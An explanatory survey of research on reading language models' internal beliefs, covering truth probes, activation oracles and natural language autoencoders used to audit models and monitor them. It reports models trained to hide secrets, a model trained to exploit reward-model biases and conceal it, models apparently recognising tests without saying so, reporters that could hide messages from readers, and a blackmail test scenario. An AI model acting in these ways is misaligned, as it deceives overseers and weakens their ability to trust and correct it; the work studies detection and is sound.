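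A probe trained on all these domains together did well on every one, so a general direction exists, but it is hard to find from one domain. This is a problem for ELK, where developers can't collect examples of deceptions they have not thought of. Later training may make the problem worse. In the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on factual kinds of truth detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

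In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) also found that probes trained on different question sets point in almost unrelated directions in two of three small models. They report that a direction calculated from 50 examples identifies correct answers better than the model's own answer probabilities do. However, an index also lists the paper as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests the opposite conclusion, so the reported advantage is weak evidence.

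*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether truth probes follow a speaker's opinions. The researchers had models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and compared false statements the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, with false statements the character would have rejected. If a truth probe tracked what the character would say, it should score the false statements the character would have believed about as highly as true ones.

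The probe's scale puts the average false statement at 0 and the average true one at 1. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character, the model correctly gave the persona's identity 98% of the time, but the probe's scores for falsehoods the character believed rose by only 0.05. The model stood by these falsehoods only 14% of the time when challenged. A character's beliefs did have some effect on the probe. Falsehoods the character believed consistently scored higher than those it would have rejected.

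More intensive character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model malicious in general, caused the largest change, raising scores for false claims such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28. Some training may therefore change what a model believes, in which case an honest reporter would report the new false belief.

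After the ordinary character training, the falsehoods that characters believed scored 0.43, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, which is far above the average for false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly track how likely or coherent a statement sounds. They reply that the direction separating the claims a character believes from those it rejects is almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. This cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosines predict fairly poorly whether one probe will work on another probe's data.

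### Telling a translator from a simulator

A decisive experiment would train a probe on statements that people judge correctly, then test it on statements where the model has information that would correct the mistakes of the people it might be simulating. A direct translator would answer from that information, while a simulator would repeat the mistakes. Researchers would also have to show that the model has the information, for example by training a second probe on the true answers, because a direct translator could also answer wrongly if the model lacked it.

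The truth and the speaker's opinion should vary independently, as they do in Sturgeon and colleagues' full set of statements. If the model knows the facts, the two reporters should give these scores:

| Statement | Direct translator | Simulator of the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the speaker believes it | High | High |
| True, but the speaker rejects it | High | Low |
| False, but the speaker believes it | Low | High |
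| False, and the speaker rejects it | Low | Low |

The results for ordinary role-play are much closer to the first column of scores than to the second. This is evidence against a simulator of Darwin, but not against a simulator of a well-informed modern reader, who would also reject the aether. The results from the quirky models have the same weakness, since Alice is always right.

The diamond dataset comes closer, because the evaluator sees only the measurements and a fake positive would fool anyone who relied on them. But a careful programmer who read the code could still work out that the diamond was gone, so a probe that simulated that programmer would also pass.

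Researchers can exclude this last kind of simulator only if the model has evidence that its evaluators can't interpret. The drone that measures distances with lasers would be a suitable subject. Researchers could train a reporter on distances that the operator judges correctly from the camera image, then test it on objects whose distance the operator misjudges, using a tape measure to find the true distances.

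## Reporters that describe activations in words

A probe scores a single property, whereas a general reporter has to take any question in ordinary language and answer it in words. The nearest existing systems are language models trained to read the activations of another language model, the target. The target corresponds to the predictor, and the reporter usually starts as a copy of the target.

### How an activation oracle works

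Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained reporters of this kind for Claude Haiku 3.5 and three models with public weights. They built on LatentQA, an earlier method that researchers had tried only on narrow topics. For the three public models, an oracle answers a question as follows:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record its activations at one layer for one or more tokens (words or parts of words).
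2. The researchers write a prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer number, a placeholder for each recorded activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, they add each recorded activation, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle processes the rest of the prompt and writes an answer.

The third step uses the formula

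h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 400, for example, v shrinks to length 10 before the researchers add it. Without this scaling, activations from some layers could drown out everything else in the prompt. LatentQA replaced h with v instead. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this at the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

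The training set has about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 64,000 | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The target's instructions |
| Classification | 336,000 | "Is this statement true?" | Labels from existing datasets |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which words came just before or after? | The text itself |

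A system prompt is the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. In some of these examples, the oracle gets activations only from the conversation, so it has to infer the instructions from their effects. Context prediction needs no labels, so developers can produce as many examples as they like. It also helped with the other tasks. When the researchers kept the total at 400,000 examples but used context prediction for 60% of them, most test results improved.

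### Tests on models with hidden knowledge

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle only on the original target model, then tested it on copies that had been further trained to keep a secret. In one test, 20 models each hint at a secret word but never say it. In another, models act on an assumption about the user's gender but deny having it. In a third, a model follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction says.

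The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. It recovered the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It identified the user's gender about 97% of the time, which was also better than those earlier methods. On two of the three tests, the oracle matched or beat the best method that uses only the model's outputs, which has the model continue a message beginning "The secret is".

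An oracle that always guessed the same word would be right for one of the 20 models, or 5%, assuming their words all differ. A score of 21% is well above that, but the oracle is still usually wrong. The encoded instruction is weaker evidence, because an oracle might recover the code from the activations and decode it without relying on anything the target had worked out.

In a fourth test, the oracle received the difference between a trained model's activations and the original model's on the same prompt. The trained models had learned to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports, but the prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An auditing agent that used the oracle's descriptions scored an average of 2 out of 5, about the same as when it used an existing method. A score of 2 means roughly identifying the training topic. Higher scores required noticing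 that something was wrong with the model, which may have been impossible because most of the models behaved normally on other topics.

Karvonen and colleagues say that the oracle often guesses wrongly. Because nobody trained it to express uncertainty, it usually answers anyway.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Training on labels assumes that somebody already knows what the activations contain. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) objects that such labels are "a guess about what activations contain". Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a way around this problem, in which a second model tries to rebuild the activation from its description alone, because nobody can check directly whether the description is accurate.

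Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied this method to three Claude models. A natural language autoencoder consists of a verbalizer, which turns an activation into four or five short passages of text, and a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the target model. Training has two stages:

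1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
2. The verbalizer describes new activations, and the reconstructor rebuilds them. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation, ĥ, is close to the original, h. The reconstructor learns from the same error, ‖h − ĥ‖². A penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to the style it learned in the first stage.

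Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error) ÷ (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that ignores the description and always gives the mean scores 0. The autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second.

The method helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the answer long before the model wrote anything in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is good evidence for the descriptions because the researchers could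 check the training examples without relying on them.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained for one model also works on lightly retrained versions of it, explaining nearly as much variance. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* uses a different reward. Its generator receives a direction in the target model's activations and writes a text. The reward increases as the target's activations on that text point more nearly in the chosen direction.

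### What each reward counts as truthful

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that researchers trained these readers to say different things about an activation. Each training reward therefore implies its own standard for a good report.

An activation oracle's answer counts as right if it matches the label. For the classification questions, this is the baseline strategy from the 2021 ELK report, and a human simulator would fit the labels as well as a direct translator. The labels for the system prompt questions depend on instructions that the oracle may not have received, so these questions are closer to having the vault's operator label the footage. Context prediction rewards the oracle for recovering the text rather than for reporting what the target has inferred from it.

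An autoencoder's description is good if it contains enough information to identify the target's internal state. This criterion is close to the prizewinning ELK proposal that a reporter's answers should help a second AI guess the predictor's state, and it has an advantage over training on labels. If two SmartVault plans produce the same footage but only one tampers with the camera, a direct translator's descriptions would help the reconstructor tell their activations apart, and a human simulator's would not.

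The advantage may be very small, though. If tampering accounted for 0.5% of the variance in the activations, a verbalizer that never mentioned it could still score 0.995. Existing autoencoders leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and their descriptions have room for fewer than 500 tokens, so mentioning the tampering would leave less room for many other facts.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise the more basic objection that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. For example, a verbalizer might write "the room is quiet" when, and only when, the target represents a hacked camera. The reconstructor would learn to rebuild the activation accurately from that phrase, but a person reading it would learn nothing about the camera.

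The Alignment Research Center similarly objected that, under the prize proposal, a reporter could hide messages in its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the text rather than on particular words. But the test would miss a signal like the quiet room, because the paraphrase "there is no noise in the room" would work just as well.

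The reward doesn't favour readable English either. In some early experiments without the first stage, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

The third reward, computed from the target's own activations, is high when reading a text puts the target into a state similar to the one being described. A story about a jewel theft might do this as well as the sentence "a thief has taken the diamond". Such a story can help researchers find out what a direction responds to, but it asserts nothing about the vault, so this reward cannot define a truthful answer to a question.

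### Reading the activations or guessing

The main objection to all these reporters is that they are capable language models and may be able to guess what the target believes. A reporter might recover from the activations that a text is about a vault at night, then guess that the target suspects a thief, since thieves are common in such stories. It would then be simulating a reader of the text, much as the human simulator simulates a person watching the footage.

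The simplest control gives the describing model the original text instead of the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations seemed to add nothing to what the describing model could get from the text. The same problem affects the tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to track progress during training. They acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of them.

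A stricter test uses facts that are not in the text. In PersonaQA, researchers train the target on biographies of invented people, then show it only a name and ask the reporter about that person. Earlier reporters did hardly better than chance. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the test with 100 people and shuffled their attributes so that stereotypes would not help. For example, "Ahmed Hassan" might come from Italy and like jollof rice.

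| System | Correct answers about the invented people |
|---|---|
| Untrained reporter, public models | about 5% |
| Activation oracle, public models | about 14% |
| Activation oracle, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% |
| The public target models themselves, asked directly | over 80% |

The oracles had never seen the biographies, so they must have read some of these facts from the activations. They missed most of what the targets knew, but the recorded activations may not have contained it in a usable form. On a related dataset, even linear probes were right only 25% of the time. The targets' knowledge was also fragile, since their accuracy fell to about 55% on yes-or-no questions.

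Researchers can also record activations when a secret should not be active. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) does this by giving the target unrelated prompts such as "What is 15 times 27?" If an oracle often names the hidden concept from these activations, it is probably relying on a prior bias or making up an answer. Its score on the unrelated prompts is therefore a baseline for judging its other scores.

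Another precaution is to give the reporter no question, since a question can suggest its own answer. The reporter in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) and Anthropic's verbalizer both work this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an oracle asked whether the target thought the user was Russian could just guess, whereas a verbalizer that mentions Russian unprompted has had no such hint. They also trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction.

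A verbalizer can still draw on what it learned in its own training, which matters for Anthropic's most impressive result. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a University of Oxford study. According to the documents, the study showed that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, share 52 biases. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents that investigated the model with an autoencoder could trace its odd behaviour to its knowledge of the biases, even without access to its training data. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the Oxford study.

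However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of this same model, so what it wrote about the study might have come from its own weights rather than the activations. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a later layer, though, the descriptions still mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so the content seems to depend on the activations. A cleaner test would start the verbalizer from the ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the documents. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles have this advantage because their weights did not contain the secrets.

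### Editing a description

Researchers can also test a description by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two activations to the model's own activation. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or a rhyme for it.

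This edit might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment avoided naming the desired output. The researchers told the model in a system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often.

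Both experiments show that the descriptions are connected to states that influence what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second experiment as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that adding the difference may have the same effect as a new line in the prompt about a penalty for even numbers. The experiment cannot show whether the original state was a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

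### False claims and hidden suspicions

Verbalizers often invent details. For example, a description of activations from a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty might cite a historical source that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific ones, and a claim is more likely to be true if it also appears in the descriptions of nearby tokens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to find false claims by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstructor's output became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the reconstruction steadily improved. This supports Šekrst and Geld's view that the reward does not measure truth.

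These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can read. The claims that matter for ELK, about what the model believes, are harder to test. The most careful attempt examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested without saying so. The researchers generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description mentioned a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never expressed suspicion in writing. For comparison, the method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

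The measure also rose and fell as expected when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of being tested. More realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked artificial wording or a benchmark's format would behave the same way. The same difficulty arises in separating a feature for the diamond from one for the guard's belief about it. The experiments show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but they don't show that the model believes it is in a test.

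### Use in monitoring

Attempts to make activation oracles more dependable have had limited success. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list invented answers and vagueness as serious problems, and warn that oracles are hard to evaluate because they may just be recovering the input text. They made four changes to the training, such as using text written by the target model and giving the oracle activations from more layers. The oracles became much more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable.

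Developers increasingly need such tools because they can learn less from what models write. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey thinks translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. But the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

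That assessment fits the evidence. When a description suggests that something is wrong, investigators can check it by other means, as they did with the mistranslated training data. They learn much less when a description mentions nothing unusual. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on everything a model does would take too much compute, and it may be unable to put some information into words. In one of Anthropic's tests, which gives a model the chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed suspicion of a test less often than the model's own writing did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from answers thousands of tokens long, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.
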